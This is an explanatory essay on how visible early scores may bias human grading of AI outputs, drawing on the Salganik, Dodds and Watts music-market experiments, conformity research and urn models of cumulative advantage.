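# Visible early scores in human grading of AI outputs, and what the Salganik music-market experiment predicts about them

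## What is cumulative advantage, and when do graders see each other's scores?

People who build or study AI chatbots often ask human graders to score the chatbots' answers. Suppose three graders score one answer from 1 to 5. Working blind, meaning without seeing each other's scores, they give 2, 4 and 4, an average of 3.3. Now suppose they can see earlier scores, and each grader after the first moves halfway from their own opinion towards the average so far, then rounds to a whole number. If the grader who dislikes the answer goes first, the scores are 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.7. If that grader goes last, the scores are 4, 4 and 3, an average of 3.7. Changing only the order moves the average by a whole point.

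Cumulative advantage is a process in which an item that is ahead gains faster because it is ahead. Sociologists have looked for it in scientific careers and in the market for music. It is an open question whether visible early scores cause a similar process when people grade AI outputs.

### What the scores are for, and why people still give them

Graders range from contract workers to specialists. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a newspaper report on the contractors who rate Google's AI products, whose pay started at $16 an hour for general work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising physicians compared four AI systems' answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written which answer.

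Comparisons like these rank models, while other human judgements are used in training. OpenAI has people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models, according to leaked documents described in Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). Scores can also affect whether a company releases a model. For its September 2026 assessment of a model named Claude Mythos 5.1, the AI company Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model would help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it 0. Partly from such ratings, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but objected that it depended too much on subjective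 judgements from perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of them chemists. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the chemists saw each other's scores. If they did, the first score shown could have made a large difference to the result, since there were only three of them.

Work with a checkable answer doesn't need human graders. People are still used mainly where, as *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) notes, exact correctness does not capture quality. AI judges, language models that score another model's outputs, have a mixed record on such work. Feng and colleagues gave three AI judges the same comparisons as the physicians. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, the three judges scored 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20. OpenEvidence, a company whose own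 tool won the comparison, supplied the questions and emailed the surveys, which is a reason for caution about the winner but less so about the disagreement over the other systems. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of systems that write literature reviews, experts put human drafts first, while the AI judge rated them far below those of a language model.

Close agreement between an AI judge and human graders can still mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test on business decisions, the AI judge correlated with human scores better than the humans did with each other, yet it overrated the best models and underrated the worst. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that an AI judge of research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while pairs of experts matched each other only 58% of the time. That result rests on ten pairs of reports, but it is a reason not to treat the human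 score as the truth. Some of the disagreement between experts is information about the answer, and a grader who shifts towards a colleague's score removes some of that information.

### The Matthew effect, herding and anchoring

The idea of cumulative advantage comes from the sociology of science. Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that someone less known made independently. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "For unto every one that hath shall be given". He later wrote that Zuckerman should have been credited as his co-author.

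Twenty years later, Merton described cumulative advantage in general terms in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988). An initial advantage brings further advantage, so the gap between those ahead and those behind widens "until dampened by countervailing processes". A lead can therefore grow for a while and then stop, and Merton warned against assuming that early growth would continue without limit.

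Herding differs from cumulative advantage. People herd when seeing earlier scores or choices moves their own closer to them. The three graders at the start herd, but there is no cumulative advantage among them, because the first score pulls later ones toward it without its lead growing. A lead grows only if being ahead brings something more, such as attention. If users of a website choose which answers to read by vote count, an answer that is two votes up gets more readers, and so more chances of a third vote. Listeners in the music experiment of 2004 and 2005 faced a similar choice, since they could see how often others had downloaded each song before deciding what to play.

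Either process can produce path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the qualities of the items. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, describe the extreme case from mathematical models, in which indistinguishable starting points "lock in" to very different outcomes.

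Anchoring can look just like herding, but it doesn't require other people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes it as a bias towards the first option a person sees, especially a plausible one. Salganik and Watts cite experiments in which false listing prices shifted estate agents' valuations of houses, and others in which the anchor was plainly irrelevant. So a grader who moves towards a visible score of 2 may be trusting the colleague who gave it, or may just be anchored on the number.

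### Why a grader might follow an earlier score

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence that earlier experiments had not separated, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational influence is accepting what others report as evidence about reality, as when a grader thinks other graders may have spotted an error that she missed. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, as when a grader doesn't want to be the odd one out.

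Their experiment shows the effect of the second motive. College students judged which of three lines matched a fourth, an easy task, after seeing what they believed were other participants' answers. On 24 of 36 judgements, those answers were unanimous and wrong. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made an average of 5.9 errors in the direction of the others' answers. Deutsch and Gerard told another set of students, in the same booths, that they belonged to a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.5 such errors, about twice as many, even though they had the same evidence and a stronger reason to be accurate. Seven of the fifteen spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the group, while none of the comparison students did.

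A small change to the procedure reduced errors of this kind. Students made 7.1 of them when they sat face to face, and 1.7 when they first wrote their own answer on an unsigned sheet that nobody would collect.

Normative pressure should be weaker among strangers. *The Social Contagion of Generosity* ties it to lasting relationships, such as those among colleagues, which would make a standing panel of experts more exposed to it than online workers who never meet. But an employer can also create this pressure by paying graders to agree. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers told essay graders that they were more likely to get a bonus if their scores were similar to other graders' scores. Such a bonus rewards careful reading when graders can't see each other's scores, but it would reward copying if they could.

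The motive also affects whether the grader keeps their own opinion. Psychologists distinguish compliance, in which a person agrees in public but thinks as before, from acceptance, in which the person's mind has changed. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* builds on that distinction. A second score given in private could recover the original opinion of a grader who merely complied, but not of one who was persuaded.

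It is often reasonable to follow other people's judgements for the information they carry. Suppose graders pass or fail answers, passes and fails are equally common, and every grader is right 70% of the time. A grader inclined to fail an answer sees that two colleagues have passed it. If those two judged independently, they have a 70% chance of being right, so the grader should switch. Groups can be accurate for the same reason. The majority of three independent graders is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this theorem about juries in the eighteenth century.

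How much a second opinion adds depends on whether it was formed independently. Mercier and Morin (2019), in *Majority rules*, give the example of two friends, Lana and Patricia, who both say that an acquaintance is rude. If Patricia believes it only because Lana told her, her opinion adds little to Lana's. Likewise, if the second colleague copied the first, their two passes count as one, so the odds for our hesitant grader are even and the grader no longer has a reason to switch. If everyone copies the first grader, a panel of any size is right 70% of the time, no better than one person. A grader who sees only a count on a screen can't tell whether the scores behind it were independent.

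What helps a grader therefore conflicts with what helps the people who use the scores. Salganik and Watts observe the same conflict in markets, where popularity gives each buyer useful information, but the totals become less informative once buyers act on it. In the limiting case, which economists call an information cascade, a run of people each sensibly ignore their own evidence. But I would not infer from this that graders must herd.

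 Mercier and Morin, reviewing the experiments, found that people usually give their own opinion too much weight against a majority's, not too little.

### How an earlier score becomes visible

The clearest case is a running tally, such as a count, average or ranking, shown beside the item and updated as scores come in. Each later grader sees a single number that already reflects how earlier graders reacted to previous versions of it.

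In some programmes, a second reviewer opens the item with the first reviewer's mark already filled in and either confirms or changes it. The second reviewer sees only one earlier opinion, but it comes from a particular person, who may be senior, and confirming it usually takes less effort than defending a change.

Graders may also talk to each other, for instance to settle a disagreement, which is one form of what grading programmes call adjudication. This can help a lot because they share reasons as well as scores. In experiments with logic problems that Mercier and Morin discuss, one person with the right answer and a good argument nearly always persuaded a group that agreed on a wrong one. But proof can rarely settle whether a chatbot's advice deserves a 3 or a 4, and graders in a discussion are face to face, where Deutsch and Gerard found more conformity than in the booths.

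The earlier score may come from an AI model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked the factual accuracy of sentences with help from a model. When they saw the model's verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model had got wrong. An AI judge can also influence the scores of every item, with the same bias each time, whereas a harsh human grader affects only the items they happen to score first. If developers then use the resulting human labels to test the AI, they are partly testing it against itself. Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's measured performance rose when the annotators had seen AI suggestions.

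### Does one score move, and does the result change?

A yes to the first question does not settle the second. In the example with three graders, if the one who dislikes the answer is equally likely to come first, second or third, the three possible averages are 2.7, 3.7 and 3.7. Their mean is 3.3, the same as the blind average. So a company that scores thousands of answers from each of two models, with the graders in random order, could have many shifted scores and still pick the right model, because the shifts up and down cancel. A panel of three experts judging a single model before release grades in only one order, so there are no opposite shifts to cancel out its own.

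The effects also don't cancel out when the early scores are all skewed in the same direction, as they would be if they came from an AI judge that favors machine-written prose, or when early scores determine which answers people grade at all.

Salganik and Watts give an example from auctions in which the effect on individuals would lead you to predict the wrong outcome. In real auctions, a low opening price can lead to a higher final price than a high opening price does, even though people anchor on prices. A plausible reason is that a low opening price attracts more bidders, an effect that no study of a single bidder's valuation would detect.

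To find out whether visible scores change a result, one has to know what the result would have been without them. Salganik and Watts illustrate the difficulty with Harry Potter, which eight publishers rejected. If a fan says the book succeeded because it was what people wanted, sales figures can't disprove it. Testing the claim would require rerunning history several times from the day of publication to see whether the book always became a hit or only sometimes did. Nobody can do that with a published novel, but researchers can give several separate groups the same unknown songs and let each group see only its own choices.

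## What did the music-market experiment do and find?

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports two experiments with 48 songs and 14,341 people, run back to back from October 2004 to March 2005. The same song could do well in one group and badly in another, even though the groups were alike and every song started with no downloads.

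### Eight copies of one market

The songs had to be unknown so that participants wouldn't already have opinions about the bands. The researchers drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of PureVolume, a website where bands posted their music, and dropped those that had toured widely or whose pages had many visits. Of the 133 bands they wrote to, 51 agreed to take part. The researchers used 48 songs because that was the most that would fit legibly on a computer screen. A student-radio DJ and a music editor checked the list and recognised none of the bands.

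Most participants came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers and young adults, and their only reward was free music. The experimenters' website assigned a fifth of participants to an independent group, whose members saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. They did not know that other worlds existed. In each experiment, each world had about 700 people and the independent group had about 1,400.

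Participants clicked on a song, rated it while it played, from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), and then decided whether to download it. They then returned to the menu, where they could pick another song. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none, so download counts stayed low. In experiment 1, the average song finished with about 17 downloads in each world, which made a lead of five or six downloads large.

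The menu showed download counts but not other participants' star ratings, so the experiment did not test how seeing someone else's rating affects the rating a person then gives. A grader who sees a colleague's score beside an answer is in that situation, and any prediction about such graders from the music market has to allow for the difference.

The two experiments differed in how they displayed the songs. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each participant, with the download counts beside them. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The independent group in experiment 2 also saw a single column, but in random order and without counts. Popular songs in experiment 2 therefore had two advantages, a high download count and a position near the top of the page, and no group in that experiment saw one without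 the other.

The mix of participants also changed, from about 36% female in experiment 1 to 74% in experiment 2, probably because the advertisements ran in different parts of the Bolt site. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, but it makes the comparison between the two experiments less well controlled than the comparisons within each.

Participants could also have talked to each other. To limit the effect of this, the researchers excluded anyone who had heard about a particular song from a friend or about the experiment from one of the bands, and they ignored anything a participant did more than two hours after registering. Some information may still have passed between worlds, but that would have made the worlds more alike, so it cannot explain why they differed.

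### How the researchers measured inequality and unpredictability

Both measures start from a song's market share, m, which is its downloads divided by all the downloads in that world. For inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

Here S is the number of songs, and the double sum adds the differences in share between all pairs of songs, counting each pair twice. G is 0 when all songs have the same share. If one song takes every download, G is 1 − 1/S, which is 0.98 for 48 songs.

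The unpredictability of a song, uᵢ, is the difference in its share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds (eight worlds make 28 pairs). The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average of uᵢ over all songs. If every song has the same share in every world, U is 0.

Suppose there are only two songs and two worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 | Difference between worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
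| Share of song A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of song B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.1 | 0.2 | |

In world 1 the songs' market shares differ by 0.2. Counting the pair twice gives 0.4, and dividing by 2S, which is 4, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.1. Unpredictability is 0.3, because each song's share changed by 0.3 between the two worlds. If the shares in world 2 had instead been 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.1 in both worlds, so inequality alone would not have shown that the winner had changed.

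The independent group formed only one world, so there was nothing to compare it with. The researchers therefore split it at random into two halves, measured the difference between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They had made the group twice as large as each world with visible counts so that each half would match those worlds in size. The halves always differ a little, because by chance one half gets more fans of a given song. The researchers tested whether worlds with visible counts differed by more than that.

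### Which songs won, and how often

In experiment 1, the Gini coefficient was 0.24 in the independent group, which chose without seeing counts, and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In experiment 2, it was 0.19 in the independent group and between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds. All sixteen worlds were more unequal than the independent group in the same experiment, and every world in experiment 2 was more unequal than every world in experiment 1. On average, the worlds' coefficients exceeded the independent group's by about 0.10 in experiment 1 and about 0.31 in experiment 2.

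Experiment 1 is better evidence about the effect of visible counts alone. Each participant saw the songs in a different random order, so no song could benefit consistently from its position on the page, and the extra inequality must have come from the counts. The much larger increase in inequality in experiment 2 came from the counts and the ordering together.

Outcomes were also less predictable when people could see the counts. In both experiments, a randomly chosen pair of worlds nearly always differed more than two random halves of the independent group did (p < .01). Unpredictability in the worlds rose by about 50% from experiment 1 to experiment 2. The 2006 article presents this rise as a finding, but three years later Salganik and Watts put its p-value at about .06 and noted that it is not significant by common standards. Some of the rise may also be arithmetic, because the same reshuffling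 moves more of the market when the leading songs have larger shares. The evidence that visible counts make outcomes less predictable is therefore strong, but the evidence that making the counts more prominent increases the effect is weaker.

One song illustrates the size of the effect. To explain the layout of its data files, *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) uses the first line of one file, which covers "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky. In the eight worlds of experiment 1, people downloaded the song 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 times. The independent group, which had twice as many people as each world, downloaded it 44 times, so a world should have produced about 22 downloads. If everyone had chosen alone, each world's count would usually have fallen between about 13 and 31. Three of the eight worlds fell outside that range, one of them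 with nearly twice the expected number.

The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly in any world, and the ones it liked least rarely did well. The rest could finish almost anywhere. The best songs varied most from world to world in market share, but the middling songs varied most in rank, because their shares were so close together that a handful of downloads could move a song many places.

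This matters for the best-known story about the experiment, in which the song "Lockdown" by 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another. The story is true. Salganik tells it in his book *Bit by Bit*, though he doesn't say which of the two experiments it comes from. But it is probably an extreme example, because each experiment had 48 songs and eight worlds, which gives many contrasts to choose from, and ranks exaggerate small differences in the middle of the table. "This Upcoming Winter" is a fairer illustration, since it seems to appear in the documentation only because it comes first in the file.

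Not every odd early event had a lasting effect. In one world of experiment 1, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, and inequality dropped sharply. By the end, that world had a Gini coefficient of 0.33, in line with the others. The participant had raised the counts together, so no song gained a lead.

### What "quality" means here

Salganik and colleagues reported in their 2006 article that a song's success depended only partly on its quality, which they defined as its share of downloads in the independent group. This was a sensible definition because people in that group could not follow each other's choices, so their downloads reflected what this audience liked before anyone influenced it. It also meant that the researchers did not have to judge the songs themselves.

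But this measures taste, and a different audience could give a different answer. Salganik and Watts later switched to the word "appeal" and noted that appeal is not necessarily the same as quality. The counterpart in AI grading is the average of many blind scores, but all the graders may have missed the same factual error.

The measure of quality is also noisy. The independent group in experiment 1 made 1,578 downloads, or about 33 per song, so chance alone would typically move a song's measured quality up or down by about a sixth. This error causes part of the mismatch between quality and success, and would do so even if participants had not influenced each other.

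Salganik and Watts calculated how much the choices of the independent group, where people chose alone, would have helped to forecast the result of a single world. They measured error by adding up the gaps between each song's forecast share of downloads and its actual share. For a world in experiment 2, a forecast that gives all 48 songs an equal share has an average error of 0.77, which means that just under two-fifths of the downloads went to different songs than forecast. Using the independent group's shares instead reduces the error by only 16%, to 0.65, which still puts about a third of the downloads on the wrong songs.

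The average over all eight worlds followed a song's appeal closely, much more so than the result in a single world. A song's average rank in experiment 1 correlated at 0.93 with its average rank in experiment 2. The accidents that helped a song in one world and hurt it in another largely cancelled out. An actual market, like a single panel of graders, runs only once, so there are no other runs to average over.

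### An older audience with different tastes

Teenagers may be unusually ready to follow each other, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with older participants in March and April 2005. They recruited most of the 2,930 people by email from an earlier, unrelated study, and divided all the participants between two worlds and an independent group. According to Salganik's data documentation, 63% of them were 25 or older, compared with 10% in experiment 2.

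The new participants had different tastes. They gave the songs lower ratings, and a song's appeal in this group correlated at only 0.37 with its appeal in experiment 2. Dante's acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2, but it came sixth and fifth in the two worlds of experiment 3.

The overall pattern was still much the same. Inequality in the two worlds was close to that in experiment 2 and higher than the independent group's 0.27. Unpredictability was again higher than in the independent group, but it seems to have been lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because participants in the worlds listened to about seven songs each, instead of three or four, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. That is plausible, but two worlds give only one pair to compare, which is weak evidence about unpredictability.

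Salganik and Watts also tested whether success in one market predicts success in another. Compared with assuming equal shares, using the result of a world in experiment 3 to forecast a world in experiment 2 reduced the error by 2%. Forecasting in the other direction increased the error by 3%. The independent groups gave better forecasts, even when they came from the other experiment. Salganik and Watts call these comparisons "purely suggestive", but the results make sense because a popularity count reflects both what people like and accidents in one market's history, and those accidents do not carry over to another market.

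### What happened when the counts were false

In the first three experiments, the counts were accurate and early leads arose naturally. Good songs tend to get early leads, so it is hard to tell how much a lead contributed to a song's success. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts separated a song's lead from its quality by showing people false counts.

Participants first built up real download counts. The researchers then started three new worlds. One kept the true counts, and the other two began with the order inverted, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. For instance, "It Does What Its Told" by Go Mordecai started with 10 downloads in the unchanged world and 31 in the inverted ones. "This Upcoming Winter", which was near the middle of the ranking, started with 13 in all three. From then on, participants' downloads added to the totals.

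Most songs given a false lead became more popular than they would otherwise have been, and most given a false handicap became less popular. The very best songs were the exception and regained their popularity in the long run. This is the most direct evidence in the series that a lead can bring success by itself, because the experimenters, not the songs' merits, determined which songs were ahead.

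The recovery took a long time by the standards of a grading programme. The inverted worlds had about 2,000 participants each, nearly three times as many as the worlds of the first two experiments. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes one way such a recovery can happen. Many people go along with the most popular option, but a substantial number resist and choose what they think is best. Each of them makes the better option look a little more popular, which gives the next person more reason to choose it. This works only if enough people resist and enough people are still to come.

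The false counts also reduced downloads. Salganik's documentation gives 1.4 downloads per person in the unchanged world, 1.1 in each of the inverted worlds and 1.3 in the independent group, which saw no counts. The correlation between appeal and popularity fell as well.

The published total for this study is 12,207 participants. That includes the independent group from experiment 3, which also served in this study's set-up phase, so adding the two totals would count that group twice. Salganik counts 27,267 people across all four experiments.

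### Limits, reanalyses and replications

Salganik and colleagues noted that, unlike a real market, theirs had no advertising, critics or radio, offered only 48 songs, and had participants who came once and could not discuss what they heard. For these reasons, they expected social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment. Salganik and Watts added that the set of songs never changed, whereas real markets keep getting new products.

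The researchers also guessed at what would happen in designs they had not tried. They expected more songs to increase both inequality and unpredictability, and thought it important that the number of songs available be much larger than the number any one person hears. They expected songs of more similar quality to reduce inequality but increase unpredictability. None of the four experiments tested this, but if it is right, early leads would matter most when people compare things of nearly equal quality, as they often do with answers from two versions of the same AI model.

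Researchers have since disagreed about how much of the unpredictability came from people following each other. Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2012. According to MIT News, they found an indicator of a song's quality that was consistent across the worlds, and suggested that the site's layout may explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence does. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reviews two other experiments that support the point about layout, both of which separated an item's position on the page from its visible popularity. In one, by Hogg and Lerman, position had twice the effect of social influence. In the other, by Abeliuk and colleagues, ranking the items affected unpredictability more than social influence did. These findings considerably weaken experiment 2 as evidence about popularity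 counts, but they have little bearing on experiment 1, where the order was random.

The experiments show that a world's winner was unpredictable before the world opened, but it became easier to predict once the world was running. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, derived a rule for spotting the eventual winner early on, and it worked well, though not perfectly, on similar data that they had not used to construct it. We would expect the rule to work if early leads tend to last or if the better songs simply led from the start, so we can't tell from its success which of these happened.

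The replication closest to AI outputs is by Epstein and colleagues, who used AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. They divided 549 website visitors among 16 worlds, where the visitors voted for the animals they liked. In half the worlds, people saw the number of votes for each picture, and pictures with more votes were larger. In the other half, people saw no vote counts, and all pictures started at the same size. Visible votes raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08, from a baseline of 0.62, and raised unpredictability from about 0.016 to 0.026.

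Both increases agree with the music experiments, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The pandemic reduced publicity for the project, and the researchers stopped with about half of their planned 1,000 voters. They also changed their measure of unpredictability from the one they had registered in advance. Visitors could add new animals to their own world, so the worlds did not all contain the same pictures. Popular pictures were also bigger, so some people may have clicked on them because they were easier to see rather than because others had voted for them.

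Unlike in the original experiment, earlier votes affected which pictures later voters saw, even in the worlds without visible votes. The site always showed a mixture of recent pictures and those with the most votes, and in half of the worlds without visible votes it also sorted the pictures by votes. The comparison therefore measures what visible numbers and larger pictures add to this influence, which may be less than the full effect of earlier votes.

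At least one attempt did not find the effect. Antenore and colleagues ran a music market with only 10 songs and found no evidence that social influence changed the outcome, according to Epstein and colleagues. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to the small number of songs, because everyone had time to try them all and nobody needed the counts to decide which ones to play. Another possible explanation is that the experiment took place in a laboratory with the experimenter watching, which may have made people concentrate more than they would at home.

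## At which step did early leads grow in the music market?

Participants in the music market first picked a song from the menu (the selection step), then gave it stars and chose whether to download it (the scoring step). A high download count could extend a song's lead at either step, by making people more likely to try the song or by making them like it more once they heard it. The evidence suggests that early leads grew mostly at the selection step, although the best-known argument for that conclusion is weak.

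### Popular songs got more plays

Salganik and Watts calculated how likely participants were to play a song given its download rank in their world when they arrived. In experiment 1, where the songs appeared in random order, participants had about a 20% chance of playing the most downloaded song and about a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. In the independent group, whose members couldn't see the download counts, rank made no difference. In experiment 2, where the most downloaded songs were at the top of the page, participants had an almost 50% chance of playing the most downloaded song and about a 5% chance of playing one in the middle.

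Extra plays mattered because nobody could download a song without playing it first. Hendricks, Sorensen and Wiseman point out in *Observational Learning and Demand for Search Goods* that a low download count was also hard to interpret. It could mean that few people liked the song or that few had tried it, and participants couldn't tell which because the website displayed downloads but not plays.

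Salganik's data files record both. These are the figures for "This Upcoming Winter" in the eight worlds of experiment 1:

| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plays | 61 | 48 | 60 | 124 | 64 | 74 | 92 | 84 |
| Downloads | 15 | 10 | 18 | 40 | 14 | 25 | 37 | 28 |
| Downloads per 100 plays | 25 | 21 | 30 | 32 | 22 | 34 | 40 | 33 |

If people in every world had been equally likely to play the song, most worlds would have had between about 59 and 93 plays. World 2 had fewer and world 4 had far more. The download rates in the bottom row also vary, but with so few plays, chance could explain the differences even if listeners in all eight worlds liked the song equally. The worlds clearly differed in how many people tried this song, but less clearly in how much listeners liked it.

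Even the best song could get few listeners once the counts were well established. Hendricks and colleagues looked at the last 200 participants in each of the eight worlds of experiment 2. In five worlds, between 18% and 30% of these participants played the song with the highest download rate in the independent group. In two others, only 2.5% and 3.5% did.

### How much of this was position on the page?

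Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, measured the effect of position using the independent groups, where participants couldn't see download counts. In experiment 2, which listed the songs in a single column, people were more likely to play songs near the top and the last song. In experiment 1, which arranged the songs in a grid, they were more likely to play songs on the left.

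Salganik and Watts noticed that participants in experiment 2 were slightly more likely to play the least popular songs than those a little above them. They wondered whether some people were deliberately going against the crowd, or whether the bottom of a list attracts clicks. The second explanation seems more likely, because the last song in the list also got extra plays from people who saw no counts.

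Position also mattered in experiment 1, despite the random order. Hendricks and colleagues estimate that the first 200 participants in each world were about 7 percentage points more likely to play a song when it appeared first on the screen than when it appeared last. That is a large difference, since the average song had only an 8% chance of being played. Among the last 200, the difference was about 5 points, while the effect of the download counts had roughly doubled.

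### An urn that fills with downloads

Krumme and colleagues combined the effects of position and download counts in a model based on a Pólya urn. In the simplest version, you draw a ball at random from an urn, then put it back with another ball of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time, so early luck has a lasting effect.

In the music version, each song is a colour. Every visit to the menu has two steps:

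1. The listener picks song i with probability pᵢ = vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ).
2. The listener downloads the song with probability qᵢ. If so, Dᵢ goes up by one before the next pick.

Dᵢ is the song's current download count, and vᵢ is how much its position on the page attracts plays. Aᵢ is the attraction of its title and band name, which the researchers estimated from its share of plays in the independent group. They called this "appeal", but Salganik and Watts use that word differently. qᵢ is the proportion of listeners in the independent group who downloaded the song after playing it. It doesn't change with the download count, so in this model the counts affect only the selection step.

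The remaining quantity, α, determines how much titles matter compared with download counts. Krumme and colleagues chose the values that best matched the observed results, 900 for experiment 1 and 200 for experiment 2. An average song has 1/48 of the total appeal, so its title has the same effect as about 19 downloads in experiment 1 and about 4 in experiment 2. If two such songs have equally good positions, and one has five downloads while the other has none, the song with five is 27% more likely to get the next play in experiment 1 and more than twice as likely in experiment 2.

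This is cumulative advantage, but the leader's share of the market need not keep growing. If all songs are equally good and position has no effect, a song's share of the balls in the urn stays the same on average after each draw, whatever its size, so an accidental lead persists without growing. Sorting by popularity can make the lead grow, because the leader also gets the best position. Bask and Bask (2014), in *Social influence and the Matthew mechanism*, found a Matthew effect in only a quarter of the worlds with visible counts, and none in the world without them.

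The model fits experiment 2 well. The simulated worlds had an average Gini coefficient of 0.52 and an unpredictability of 0.012, compared with 0.51 and 0.0127 in the real ones. The model fits experiment 1 only loosely, even though the researchers had tuned α to these same outcomes. The simulated Gini coefficient was 0.40 and the unpredictability 0.0072, compared with real values of 0.35 and 0.008. Over the whole course of experiment 1, the typical error in the Gini coefficient was 0.093, nearly as large as the increase of about 0.10 that the visible counts had caused.

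### What would have happened with many more listeners?

Krumme and colleagues also ran their simulation of experiment 2 for 100,000 plays instead of the usual 2,500. At the rate real participants played songs, that would take about 28,000 people per world. Unpredictability in the worlds with visible counts fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. In independent worlds, unpredictability fell from 0.005 to 0.00005.

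That last number looks too small. Chance differences between independent worlds shrink with the square root of the number of plays, so 40 times as many plays should reduce them by a factor of about six, to 0.0008. Even so, 0.0008 is only a tenth of the unpredictability that remained when people could see the counts. More listeners remove the chance differences that come from independent choice, but in this model they remove only a small part of those that come from early popularity.

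Good songs benefited from the extra time. Downloads rose from about 39 per 100 plays to 51, because a growing share of plays went to songs that people liked. Krumme told MIT News that high-quality songs creep up the rankings but "it does take a long time". Salganik praised the model for reproducing his results so simply, and said he hoped someone would test its long-run predictions with new experiments.

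Real listeners may correct the ranking sooner than simulated ones. By the end of the long simulation, the counts outweigh the titles by more than 200 to 1, so hardly any simulated listeners pick a song because its title sounds interesting. Real people might keep choosing songs that way. In Salganik and Watts's experiment, the best songs did eventually recover from false low counts.

### Did the counts also change what people thought of a song?

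Krumme and colleagues concluded that social influence affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song they had played. As evidence, they present a graph comparing each song's title appeal with its download rate, which shows almost no relation (R² = 0.012). But the data come from the independent group in experiment 2, whose members never saw a download count. The graph shows that an attractive title is a poor guide to whether people will like the song, but it isn't evidence about whether a high download count affects their opinion.

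In *Of Songs and Men*, Borghesi and Bouchaud reproduced the experiment's main results with a model in which people make a single decision about each song and imitate each other in making it. Because the model has only one step, its good fit doesn't show at which step early leads grew either. The paper notes that, in the real experiment, other people's choices might have influenced both which songs people listened to and which they downloaded.

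At first sight, the totals suggest that the counts did make people more generous:

| Experiment | Downloads per play, visible counts | Downloads per play, independent group | Mean stars, visible counts | Mean stars, independent group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.293 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.401 | 0.377 | 3.31 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 0.193 | 0.143 | 2.70 | 2.55 |

The 0.377 that Salganik and Watts report for the independent group in experiment 2 is probably a mistake, because their own totals, 2,192 downloads from 5,643 plays, give 0.388. Salganik's documentation also has 0.388, and it lists an average of 3.2 stars for both groups in that experiment. The difference between the groups in experiment 2 is therefore smaller than it looks, but the difference in experiment 3 is substantial.

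All these gaps could arise without anyone changing their mind about a song. Suppose 50% of listeners who play song A download it, and 30% of those who play song B download that one. If both songs get the same number of plays, the overall download rate is 40%. If song A gets 60% of the plays because listeners can see the counts, the rate rises to 42%. Average star ratings would rise for the same reason. In the long simulation, this effect raised the download rate from 39% to 51% while every song's own rate stayed fixed.

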